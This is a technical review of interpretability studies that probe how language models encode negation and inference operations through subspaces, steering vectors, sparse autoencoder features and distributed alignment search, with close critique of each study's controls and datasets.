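*Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?* (Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas, 2026) examines whether models represent the operation that leads to an inference label or only the label. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, wrote 300 pairs for each of six operations, 1,800 in total. Each pair has one premise and two hypotheses. The original hypothesis follows from the premise, and the other is the original altered by one operation.

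They tested four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-3-4B. At the last token of the prompt, they recorded the residual stream, the attention output and the feed-forward output, which makes 12 combinations of model and component. For each operation and layer, they centered the differences and kept the first four singular vectors as the operation's subspace.

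A linear classifier then predicted the operation from a difference's projections onto the subspaces. At the best layer for each combination, its accuracy ranged from 84.8% to more than 99% on differences held out from training. Guessing would give 16.7%, and accuracy was also far lower with random subspaces.

The second measure was the subspace selectivity ratio, which compares how strongly an operation's own differences and those of the other five project onto its subspace:

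*ρ* = average |*Pd*|² for the operation's own pairs / average |*Pd*|² for the other operations' pairs

A ratio of 1 means that the subspace responds to the operation no more than to the others. The best layers had ratios between 1.16 and 2.07 for the 12 combinations, significantly higher than random subspaces would produce. The table shows the average ratios and an example of each operation for the premise "The company hired three new engineers last month" and the original hypothesis "The company hired new engineers".

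| Operation | Altered hypothesis | Intended label | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | The company hired new staff | neutral | 2.13 |
| Quantification | The company hired no new engineers | contradiction | 1.96 |
| Co-hyponymy | The company hired new designers | neutral | 1.88 |
| Specification | The company hired new software engineers | neutral | 1.21 |
| Negation | The company did not hire new engineers | contradiction | 1.03 |
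| Antonymy | The company fired new engineers | contradiction | below 1 in several combinations |

The intended labels are wrong for two of these examples. A company that hired new engineers did hire new staff, so the abstraction example is an entailment. A company can hire three engineers and fire some of them, so the antonymy example isn't a contradiction. If many of the 1,800 pairs have the same problem, the results for these two operations are hard to interpret.

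### Operation, label or wording

Each operation has only one intended label, so a subspace for negation could represent contradiction instead. The accuracy of the six-way classifier rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that the differences contain only the label. If they did, the classifier would have to guess among the three operations that share a label and would be right a third of the time.

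Aljaafari and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish three operations with the same label. The classifiers identified the operation in 53.9% of the contradictions and 65.5% of the neutral pairs, compared with 33.3% for guessing. These scores are surprisingly low, because a classifier that is right more than 90% of the time among six operations must also be good at separating three with the same label. The classifiers in the second test must have used less of the information in the hidden states.

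In another check, they estimated a subspace for the labels and removed it from the differences. This subspace accounted for 87.8% of the variation, and removing it raised the average selectivity ratio from 1.185 to 2.841. They take the increase as evidence of structure specific to each operation. This is probably correct, but removing anything the operations share should raise the ratio somewhat. For example, suppose the average squared projection is 10 for an operation's own pairs and 9 for the others, and 8 of each comes from a shared component. Removing that component raises the ratio from 10/9 to 2. It also isn't clear that the shared component is the label, since every altered hypothesis differs from a sentence that follows from the premise, and the model may respond to the mismatch similarly each time.

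The differences that remain after removing the label could come from the wording. Claude wrote the pairs for each operation separately, so the operations differ in their sentences as well as in the change made to them. The original hypotheses have a median length of five tokens for antonymy and ten for quantification. Negation and abstraction lengthen the median hypothesis by two tokens and quantification by one, while the other three operations leave it the same. In Qwen2.5-3B, the classifier reached 95.9% on the feed-forward output of the second layer, although this model starts to favor the correct label only in the last quarter of its layers. This suggests that the classifier can recognize the edit well before the model has computed what the edit implies. Applying all six operations to the same original sentences would remove at least the differences in topic and sentence type.

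The quantification result is little evidence of how models represent quantifiers. Claude was instructed to replace a quantifier with a very different one so that the hypothesis contradicted the premise, and the paper's examples use "no". But "The company hired no new engineers" is true in the same situations as "The company did not hire new engineers". If the subspaces reflected the result of the operation, these two hypotheses should give similar results. Yet the average ratio is 1.96 for quantification and 1.03 for negation, so the measure must depend on something other than truth conditions. The experiment also doesn't compare "every" with "some" or test monotonicity in either argument of a quantifier.

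Centering could explain much of negation's low ratio. Nearly every negation pair adds the same word, so negation may be the most uniform of the six operations. If "not" added the same vector to every hidden state, centering would remove that vector, and the four singular vectors would describe only accidental variation between sentences. If "not" affected some sentences more strongly than others, centering would leave some of the shift in place. This explanation is an inference from the formulas, and repeating the analysis without centering would test it.

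The ratios of different operations aren't directly comparable either. If one operation changes hidden states twice as much as another in every direction, its squared projections are four times as large, and so is its ratio. A low ratio for negation may therefore mean only that adding "not" changes the last token's hidden state less than replacing "engineers" with "designers" does. Aljaafari and colleagues describe the ratio as independent of such differences in scale, but this is true only between layers, where the changes from all operations grow together. Dividing each squared projection by the squared length of the whole difference would correct for differences in scale between operations.

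### Steering an inference label

Aljaafari and colleagues next steered the models with either the mean difference or the first singular vector, scaled to length 1. They added 5, 10 or 20 times the vector to the residual stream for original hypotheses and subtracted it for altered ones. The table shows how often the model switched to the intended label, in percent, at the best layer and step size. The first number in each cell is for the mean difference and the second for the singular vector.

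| Model | Adding negation | Undoing negation | Adding quantification | Undoing quantification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 96 / 56 | 28 / 0 | 26 / 30 | 6 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6 / 0 | 98 / 100 | 22 / 68 | 0 / 100 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56 / 6 | 30 / 62 | 42 / 12 | 28 / 100 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Steering worked in three of the four models, but very unevenly. The mean difference did better than the singular vector in 20 of the 33 comparisons without a tie, which isn't a significant advantage. Some of the zeros for singular vectors may be accidental. Both *v* and −*v* satisfy the definition of a singular vector, so adding *v* may push the model away from negation instead of toward it.

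Even the high rates don't show that the model applied a negation. Every original pair is an entailment and every negated pair is a contradiction, so a direction that simply makes the model answer "contradiction" would also produce a high rate. Likewise, steering that makes the model always answer "entailment" would score 100% on undoing an operation.

A better test would start from a contradiction, such as the premise "The company hired no engineers" and the hypothesis "The company hired engineers". Negating the hypothesis gives "The company did not hire engineers", which the premise entails. Steering along a direction for negation should therefore change the answer to "entailment", while steering along a direction for contradiction should leave it unchanged.

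The paper includes one relevant comparison, in which it steers each operation's pairs with the singular vectors of the other operations. If the vectors represented only labels, the negation vector should also have turned antonymy and quantification pairs into contradictions. Instead, it had the weakest effect on other operations, changing answers only 1.8 percentage points more often than a random direction did. The largest effect, 11.2 points, came from using the specification vector on antonymy pairs, which have a different label. However, these are averages over all layers and all four models. The negation vector also rarely worked on negation itself, except in Phi-3-mini, so its weak effect on other operations isn't strong evidence that it is specific to negation.

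Gemma-3-4B had the highest selectivity ratio (2.07) but barely responded to steering. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that a model can have well-separated subspaces without being easy to control through them. That may be true in general, but Gemma's weak response is probably due to steering steps that were too small. In the residual stream, the average projection onto an operation's own subspace was about 1,880 in Gemma and 7 in Qwen2.5-3B. If these numbers are lengths, a step of 20 is about 1% of a typical change in Gemma and roughly three times a typical change in Qwen2.5-3B. If they are squared lengths, it is about half a typical change in Gemma and roughly seven times one in Qwen2.5-3B. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) also notes that hidden-state vectors in Gemma 3 are unusually long, so its experiments leave the steering vectors for these models at their full length.

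### One direction for several languages

Steering with the full mean difference does work in Gemma-3-4B. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues steered this model and five others from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, as the models translated sentences. They had GPT-5.4-mini write 350 pairs of short sentences in each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". Every English sentence contained a form of "be" or a word like "will", so that negating it added only "not". Negating "She finished" also changes the verb, giving "She did not finish".

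They computed the mean difference at the negated word ("finish" in the example) from 150 of the pairs. During translation, they added or subtracted two, four or six times this vector at every token of the source sentence. They counted a translation as a success only if it had the opposite polarity, was in the requested language, wasn't garbled and otherwise kept the content. Human judges agreed with the automatic scoring in 96.5% of the cases they checked. The 100 test pairs used different predicates from the other pairs, so the results show that the direction works for new content.

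For English sentences, adding the direction negated 86.9% to 99.0% of the translations, depending on the model, and subtracting it removed 77.0% to 95.0% of negations. Random directions of the same length never added a negation and removed at most 8% of negations in any language. The success at adding negation is therefore more convincing than the success at removing it, since random changes to a model's hidden states may also delete a "not".

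The directions also worked across languages. Adding the English direction negated 48% to 100% of translations in the other three languages, and subtracting it removed 77% to 99% of negations. Transfer was weaker in some cases, such as in Llama-3.1-8B, where the French direction removed negation from only 43% of English sentences and 49% of Chinese ones. Directions from different languages had cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.82, so they overlap substantially but aren't identical. French puts "ne" and "pas" around the verb and Chinese puts 不 in front of it, so a shared direction can't represent only one particular word.

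Nguyen and colleagues had to correct these similarities for an unusual property of the Gemma models. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state accounted for 85.5% to 92.6% of the negation direction's squared length. This made directions from different languages look nearly identical. Their average similarity was 0.960, and it fell to 0.643 when the number was set to zero. Removing the number hardly affected steering. Gemma-3-12B also has such a number, which may have inflated the similarity of 0.853 that Yoon and colleagues found in that model. Such a number could also distort selectivity ratios, which depend on squared lengths.

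The direction does more than make the word "not" more or less likely in the output. In 44 cases, a model translated a Chinese sentence containing 不 without using an English negation word, for example as "Colleagues rarely order takeout". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 30 of these cases, changing the example to "Colleagues often order takeout". Because the Chinese sentences contained an explicit negation, these cases don't show that the direction also covers words like "rarely" in the source.

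Translation is a limited test of composition. To translate a negated sentence, a model has to detect the negation and express it in the right place, but it doesn't have to infer what follows from it. Steering shows that the output depends on a general polarity signal, but it doesn't show that the model has computed the reversed truth value or entailment.

The results provide even less evidence about scope. Each short sentence has one clause, and the researchers steered every token in it. They also tested 216 longer sentences, most of which probably had material outside the main clause, and steered only the main clause. Steering with the English direction negated 84% to 95% of these clauses in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, but only 58% to 86% in Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests the position of the signal helps determine what the model negates. A stricter test would steer only one of two verbs, as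 in "The dog barked and the cat slept", and check that the other stays affirmative.

Layers where negation is easy to detect aren't always good for steering. Linear probes identified polarity perfectly over a wide range of middle layers, but steering was most effective in a much narrower range. A researcher who chooses a layer by probe accuracy alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the direction.

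### Single features from sparse autoencoders

A mean difference may combine several things that change together when a sentence is negated. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help to separate them. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few vectors from a large, fixed set:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*w*₁ + *z*₂*w*₂ + … + *z*_F *w*_F

Each of the *F* features has its own vector *w*, which is the same for every text. The activation *z* measures how strongly the feature is present at a token. Training keeps nearly all activations at zero while making the sum as close to the real hidden state as possible. The SAE for Gemma-3-4B has about 16,000 features, and roughly 90 to 150 are active at a time. Because so few features are active, researchers can often guess what one stands for by looking at the words that activate it.

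Nguyen and colleagues looked for negation features in three models. They ranked each layer's features by how much more active they were on negated English sentences than on affirmative ones. In the most promising layers, they steered with each of the top ten features separately and chose the best one per model. Only a small fraction of these features had a strong effect. The table compares the chosen feature with the mean difference, using only vectors obtained from English. Each cell gives the success rates, in percent, for adding and for removing negation.

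| Model and vector | English | Russian | Hindi | Chinese, longer sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, mean difference | 98.0 / 88.0 | 98.0 / 99.0 | 97.0 / 93.9 | 95.4 / 99.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, one feature | 96.0 / 91.0 | 96.0 / 99.0 | 95.0 / 86.9 | 94.0 / 99.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, mean difference | 98.0 / 93.0 | 99.0 / 96.0 | 98.0 / 96.0 | 84.2 / 98.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, one feature | 97.0 / 95.0 | 96.0 / 95.0 | 97.0 / 92.0 | 95.3 / 98.0 |
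| Llama-3.1-8B, mean difference | 94.9 / 91.0 | 97.9 / 91.9 | 89.0 / 88.0 | 62.6 / 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one feature | 83.8 / 91.0 | 91.5 / 94.9 | 86.6 / 94.3 | 62.9 / 91.8 |

A single feature does about as well as the whole mean difference, and in Qwen3.5-9B it does better on the longer Chinese sentences. The three features seem to have different roles. The Gemma feature, from an early layer, is active mainly on negation words, and it responded to "not" or "cannot" in all 150 negated English sentences. The Llama feature responds mostly to words after the negation, and the Qwen feature responds to both.

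The Gemma result shows that successful steering can reveal little about composition. A feature that marks the presence of a negation word is a detector, which is the least demanding of the five criteria, yet adding it reverses the meaning of almost every translation. Later layers must produce the reversed meaning from this signal, much as they would from a real "not" in the sentence. Steering can therefore succeed with a vector that encodes neither the content being negated nor what negating it implies.

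Choosing features by contrast can also pick up something else that differs between the two sets of sentences. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested features in Gemma-2-9B that had been selected this way as reasoning features. It used a language model to evaluate 40 of them that didn't simply respond to particular words, and none were classified as reflecting reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues' features have better support, because they change the polarity of new sentences in the expected way and are almost inactive on affirmative ones.

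Invented words provide another safeguard, since a model can't rely on information about them from its training data. *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models* (Tariq, Cong and colleagues, ICLR 2026) used them to look for negation features in Gemma-2-27B, and found a small set at layer 10 that responds to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-". Intervening on these features inverted the model's logical judgments. Removing features in earlier layers weakened the later representations by about 40%. GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model, scored close to chance on the paper's logic tasks.

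The invented words make it unlikely that the model was just recalling facts, and a code that covers both "never" and "un-" is a good sign that the code is general. Tariq and colleagues go further and call the features semantic operators rather than word detectors. But a feature that detects any kind of negative expression would also respond to all four, and the Gemma feature in the translation experiments shows that activating a detector can be enough to change the output. Sentences with two negations would be a better test, as with BERT.

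### Function vectors for finding negation and its scope

Researchers can also get a vector from a task instead of a pair of sentences. This is how Yanaka and Yamamoto compared finding a negation word with finding its scope. To build a function vector, they recorded the output of each attention head at the last token of their prompts with ten solved examples. They averaged each head's output over many prompts and identified the ten heads whose average outputs did most to raise the probability of correct answers in prompts without examples. The function vector is the sum of these ten averages:

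*v* = *ā*₁ + *ā*₂ + … + *ā*₁₀

They added it to the hidden state at the end of a new prompt without examples. They also tried task vectors, which replace the hidden state at that position with the one from a prompt with examples. The test sentences came from product and service reviews and contained "not", "no" or "n't".

The vectors worked much better for the negation word than for its scope, but their success with the negation word is less impressive than it looks. Even with ten examples, GPT-J-6B found the right word in only 62.0% of sentences and Qwen3-4B in 64.3%, while answering "not" every time would be right in 64.7%. Yanaka and Yamamoto tested the vectors only on sentences that the model had answered correctly when given examples. If most of those sentences contained "not", a vector that just makes the model output "not" would restore most of the correct answers. Separate results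 for "no" and "n't" would show whether the vector makes the model find the negation word in the sentence.

Copying everything from the negation word to the end of the sentence gives the correct scope 55.7% of the time. With examples, Qwen3-4B reached 76.0% when it had to copy out the scope, so it did more than follow this simple rule. Its accuracy was 69.8% when it had to put brackets around the scope, 32.6% when it had to give only the last word, and 0% when it had to mark each token with a 0 or a 1. All four formats required the same information, so much of the difficulty lies in understanding or producing the answer format.

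A function vector for scope encodes a task, such as copying out the part of a sentence that "not" applies to, but not which part that is. A model could represent the scope of every "not" it reads and still need examples showing that the task is to put brackets around that scope. The weak results therefore show that the task instruction is hard to compress into one vector, but they don't show how well the hidden states represent scope. To find out, researchers would have to take the difference between the hidden states of sentences that have the same words but different scopes.

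## Learned subspaces in models without task training

Geiger and colleagues swapped entire hidden states in the 2020 MoNLI experiment, whereas distributed alignment search (DAS) swaps only a learned subspace of them. In 2026, Doan and colleagues applied DAS to negation in two general-purpose language models without changing the models' weights. Their swaps test composition more directly than steering does, because the predicted answer depends on combining a value from one prompt with values from another.

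### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS because a feature often has no coordinate of its own. They illustrate the problem with a small network that computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. It has two hidden units:

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

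*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The network answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only for the inputs (1, 1), where the sum is 1.88. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Giving the base the source's first value should change the answer to "true". Swapping *h*₁ alone doesn't do this, because *h*₁ depends on both inputs, and the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. Swapping along the direction (0.94, 0.34) works because it changes the hidden state from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28), the network's normal state for (1, 1).

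In general, the swap is

*h*′ = *h*(base) + *BBᵀ*(*h*(source) − *h*(base))

The *k* columns of the matrix *B* are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Multiplying the difference between the source and base states by *Bᵀ* gives *k* numbers, one for each of these directions, and multiplying those numbers by *B* turns them back into a vector. The new state matches the source inside the subspace and the base in all directions perpendicular to it.

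DAS finds *B* by training:

1. Choose a hypothesized variable, a layer, a token and the number of dimensions *k*.
2. Collect pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, use the hypothesis to work out what the output should be if the variable had the source's value and everything else stayed as in the base.
3. Run the model on the base input with the swap in place, and compute −log *p*(predicted output). This loss is small if the model considers the predicted output likely.
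4. Adjust *B* by gradient descent to reduce the loss, keeping its columns perpendicular and the model's own weights fixed.
5. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs.

A linear probe learns to predict a label from the hidden state, while distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in that state change the model's output when edited. This makes DAS better suited to testing whether a model uses a feature, but training might also find directions that change the output even though the model doesn't normally use them.

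### MoNLI again

In their first test on negation, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on MoNLI until it labeled every pair correctly. They looked for the two values that the simple MoNLI procedure needs, which are the relation between the two words and whether the sentences contain "not". They searched the hidden state of the special token from which BERT produces its label. At layer 9, subspaces with up to 256 of the 768 dimensions had an IIA of 100% for the two values together. Swapping individual coordinates instead gave an IIA of about 50%.

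The reported IIA looks far better than the 2020 result, when the predicted swaps worked throughout groups covering only 9% of the dataset. But it was measured on the pairs used to train the subspaces, so it doesn't show how well they generalize. The negation variable records only whether "not" is present, which is all MoNLI requires.

The researchers concluded that the subspace for the word relation held the identities of the two words separately, not the relation itself. They had trained a second, smaller subspace inside it to carry the identity of a single word, and this worked in 97% to 98% of cases. Swapping the larger subspace changed the relation only because it changed both words. In a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, however, the subspace for "these two are the same" contained no separable code for either object. A subspace can therefore have a perfect IIA, meaning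 that swapping it has the predicted effect, without containing the predicted value.

### Matching events and multiplying polarities

Each prompt in Doan and colleagues' study contains one or three assumptions and a claim, and the possible answers are T (true), F (false) and U (cannot be determined). The sentences use invented labels such as "PlaceA", so knowledge about real places doesn't help. They hypothesize that a model first finds the assumption that describes the same event as the claim and then compares their polarities.

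For each assumption, let *m* be 1 if its subject, verb and object are the same as the claim's, and 0 otherwise. As before, *p* and *q* are the polarities (+1 or −1) of the assumption and the claim. Their product, the relative polarity, is +1 if they agree. The assumption contributes

*r* = *m* × *p* × *q*

The answer depends on the sum of the contributions, with +1 giving T, −1 giving F and 0 giving U. The value of *m* works like a gate that lets the relative polarity through or blocks it. Here are the values for the claim "Emma visited PlaceA", for which *q* is +1:

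| Assumption | *m* | *p* | *p* × *q* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma did not visit PlaceA | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Jack reached PlaceB | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Lucy did not enter PlaceC | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The sum is −1, so the answer is F. If the first assumption were about PlaceB, every contribution would be 0 and the answer would be U. The hypothesis covers only prompts with at most one matching assumption, since two matching assumptions could add up to 2 or cancel out.

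Doan and colleagues first checked which models answer this way. The table gives the accuracy of seven open-weight models in percent:

| Model | One matching assumption | One non-matching assumption | Three assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7 | 94.8 | 98.1 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3 | 98.9 | 89.4 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9 | 51.7 | 71.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1 | 57.4 | 91.6 |
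| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1 | 0.1 | 50.0 |

The last two models answered T almost every time. For Llama 3.1 8B, this is probably a problem with the answer format rather than with negation, because Poulis and colleagues could read the truth of negated statements from its hidden states. Doan and colleagues had enough computing power to run DAS on only two of the three models that did well, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini.

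In the prompts with three assumptions, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini responded to the right negation. Adding or removing "did not" in the matching assumption changed the difference between Qwen3-8B's scores for T and F by 14.29 on average, while the same edit to another assumption changed it by only 0.39. For Phi-4 Mini, the changes were 10.19 and 0.66. This requires connecting each negation with the event it applies to, which is a simple form of tracking scope.

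### Telling the variables apart

A single successful swap is compatible with several explanations. Suppose the base prompt has "Emma visited PlaceA" as both assumption and claim, so the answer is T. In the source prompt the assumption is negated, so the answer is F. If swapping a subspace changes the base answer to F, the subspace might contain the assumption's polarity, the relative polarity or just the source's answer. Other source prompts distinguish some of these possibilities. The table shows the predicted answer to the base prompt for each thing the subspace might contain:

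| Source prompt | Assumption's polarity | Claim's polarity | Relative polarity | Source's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the assumption negated | F | T | F | F |
| only the claim negated | T | F | F | F |
| both negated | F | F | T | T |

Doan and colleagues trained a 64-dimensional subspace for each variable at every second layer. They tested each subspace on several such controls and reported its lowest IIA, so a subspace scores high only if it does well on all of them.

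For event matching, they also used source prompts whose answer differs from the answer predicted after the swap. For example, the base has a non-matching assumption with the same polarity as the claim, so its answer is U. The source has a matching assumption with the opposite polarity, so its answer is F. If the subspace contains only *m*, the swap should make the model treat the base's assumption as matching and answer T, because the base's polarities agree. A subspace that copies the source's answer would produce F.

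These are the IIAs in percent at the best layers, for the last token of the claim and for the position where the model gives its answer:

| Variable | Phi-4 Mini, claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer | Qwen3-8B, claim | Qwen3-8B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption's polarity | 68.3 | 41.7 | 70.2 | 15.3 |
| Claim's polarity | 77.0 | 52.4 | 88.1 | 13.3 |
| Relative polarity | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
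| Event matching | 88.4 | 68.9 | 90.7 | 62.9 |

The separate polarities have a clear effect at the end of the claim but a much smaller one where the model answers, possibly because the model has already combined them by then. The best layers in Qwen3-8B give some support to this order. At the end of the claim, the best layer was 14 for the claim's polarity, 16 for the assumption's polarity and for matching, and 18 for relative polarity. The assumption's polarity was also available at the end of the assumption, four layers earlier than at the end of the claim.

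The nearly perfect scores for relative polarity don't show whether the subspace contains a comparison of polarities or just the decision between T and F. When the events match, relative polarity always agrees with the source's answer, as the identical columns in the earlier table show, so the controls can't separate the two. Doan and colleagues acknowledge this. Their scores for event matching are lower but provide better evidence for the intended variable, because the controls there rule out copying the answer.

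The researchers also tested whether the models depend on these subspaces by replacing their values with those from random test prompts. This reduced accuracy by 35 to 64 percentage points more than doing the same to random subspaces of equal size. However, a large drop doesn't show what a subspace contains. In Qwen3-8B, the subspace trained for the assumption's polarity had an IIA of only 15.3% at the answer position, yet replacing its values reduced accuracy by 52.8 points more than the random baseline did.

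A more specific version of this test took the values from prompts about other events. Inserting values with the same polarity at the end of the claim left 88% to 98% of answers correct. Inserting values with the opposite polarity produced the predicted new answer in 77% to 95% of cases. So these subspaces carry polarity in a form that works across different events, and swapping their values usually changes the answer as predicted rather than just disrupting the model.

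### Opening the gate

If a model combines matching with relative polarity, it should be possible to supply them from two different prompts. Doan and colleagues started with a non-matching base prompt, whose answer is U. They inserted the matching subspace from a source with a matching event, and the relative-polarity subspace from another source whose events don't match. The second source's own answer is also U, so the swap can't simply copy a T or F from it. The table gives the percentage of predicted answers:

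| Model and predicted answer | Better of the two single swaps | Both swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini, F | 0.5 | 62.8 |
| Phi-4 Mini, T | 12.5 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, F | 0.7 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, T | 2.8 | 98.5 |

The two subspaces clearly interact, since neither has much of the predicted effect without the other. A second experiment, however, casts doubt on what the relative-polarity subspace contributes. Here the base events always matched, and the researchers swapped only the relative-polarity subspace. A source with the same relative polarity should leave the answer unchanged, and one with the opposite relative polarity should reverse it. The table shows how often this happened, in percent:

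| Source prompt | Phi-4 Mini, claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer | Qwen3-8B, claim | Qwen3-8B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matching, same relative polarity | 85.5 | 85.5 | 98.4 | 98.3 |
| matching, opposite relative polarity | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| non-matching, same relative polarity | 13.5 | 1.6 | 11.0 | 0.1 |
| non-matching, opposite relative polarity | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

With non-matching sources, the swap usually failed to preserve the answer when it should have. Relative polarity therefore doesn't transfer from non-matching to matching prompts. The 99% in the last row isn't evidence that it does, because a swap that reversed every answer would get the same score.

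The training data may have caused this failure. A fifth of the training pairs for relative polarity had a matching base and a non-matching source, and in all of them the source had the opposite relative polarity. Training could therefore reduce the loss by finding a subspace that reversed the answer whenever the source didn't match. Doan and colleagues point out that training never included non-matching sources with the same relative polarity, so a better-trained subspace might still transfer.

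This also suggests another possible explanation for the success of the joint swaps. Inserting only the matching subspace should produce the answer that follows from the base's own polarities, but it almost never did in that experiment, so the model probably gave the opposite answer in nearly all cases. If inserting anything from a non-matching prompt reverses the answer, the joint swap would succeed without transferring a relative polarity. Repeating the experiment with sources whose relative polarity agrees with the base's would test this.

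The models may also never compute relative polarity for events that don't match, since the answer is U either way. If so, the hypothesis would still be right about the order of the steps, but the models would compute *p* × *q* only after finding a match. Doan and colleagues can't distinguish this possibility from one in which the models compute the product whether or not the events match, but encode it differently in the two cases.

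### Other negations and natural sentences

Doan and colleagues trained the subspaces only on "did not" and tested them, without further training, on "didn't", "never", "did not ever", "failed to" and "it is not the case that". When they took the relative polarity from a "did not" sentence and inserted it into a sentence with one of the other forms, the IIA was at least 98.3% in both models.

We would expect this if the subspace contains the answer, because the answer doesn't depend on how a sentence expresses negation. The subspaces for the separate polarities are therefore a better test of a general code for negation. On "failed to", their IIAs at the end of the claim were 50% to 67%, compared with about 68% to 88% for "did not". Since "failed to" contains no negation word, this partial transfer suggests that the subspaces respond to more than "not" and its variants.

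For natural sentences, the researchers used the negated MNLI pairs from Hossain and colleagues. They selected 155 sets of four pairs in which the answer is T when the premise and hypothesis have the same polarity and F when they don't, and 101 sets in which all four answers are U. Hossain and colleagues had started with 500 MNLI pairs, so many of the originals are missing from this test. A pair such as "Two people are working on computers" and "Two people are near the computers" wouldn't qualify, because negating the premise makes the answer U.

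Even on the 155 selected sets, Phi-4 Mini answered only 54.8% of pairs correctly and Qwen3-8B 80.2%. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced exactly the predicted answer:

| Swap | Phi-4 Mini, claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer | Qwen3-8B, claim | Qwen3-8B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same relative polarity | 61.5 | 60.4 | 81.7 | 81.6 |
| Opposite relative polarity | 36.9 | 65.3 | 25.9 | 83.2 |
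| Matching to non-matching | 55.2 | 88.9 | 40.7 | 77.9 |
| Non-matching to matching | 27.1 | 65.7 | 27.2 | 63.9 |

Swaps at the answer position worked about as well as the models' accuracy allowed, but at the end of the claim, inserting the opposite relative polarity usually failed to reverse the answer. The subspace therefore transfers best at the position where it is most likely to contain the decision itself. The results for opening the gate may be weak because the hypothesis being tested defines a match as having the same subject, verb and object, while two sentences in MNLI can describe the same situation in different words.

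That definition also excludes quantifiers. "No one visited PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false, but the subjects differ, so the hypothesis gives *m* = 0 and predicts U. Doan and colleagues state this limit. The same problem arises with "Everyone visited PlaceA", which makes the claim true if "everyone" includes John. Handling such sentences would require natural logic's set relations or monotonicity rules, but Doan and colleagues kept only its treatment of "not". Their experiments therefore offer no evidence about how these models represent "every" or "no".

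### Dormant pathways

A more general objection to trained subspaces is that a swap can produce the predicted output by a route that the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number *x*. Its hidden state and output are

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

The third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit also contains the number but does not affect the output. The second unit could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0. Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and the swap is along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two units. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for the source input, although the output never normally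 depends on either of the units the swap changes.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to name the recipient in sentences such as one where Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to "Mary". They used DAS to search a feed-forward layer that earlier research had found unimportant for the task, and found a direction for the order of the names. Swapping activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Swapping the layer's entire activation slightly increased the preference. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

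Feed-forward layers are especially prone to this problem. The one in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on what follows. The researchers found no such ignored directions in the residual stream after the same layer. A direction they trained there reduced the preference for the right name by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. After a comparable removal, the reduction was 127.5%.

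The developers of DAS rejected the label "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, make three main points:

- The direction in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find the feature, and they got about 70% in the residual stream.
- In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts, so that GPT-2 XL would give one fact's answer to the other's question. Such a direction can overfit, and it only has to return the source's answer, which says little about how the model works.
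- Removing the ignored part can make a genuine direction look false. In the copying network, the third unit's direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output ignores, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using only the second part, they calculate an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

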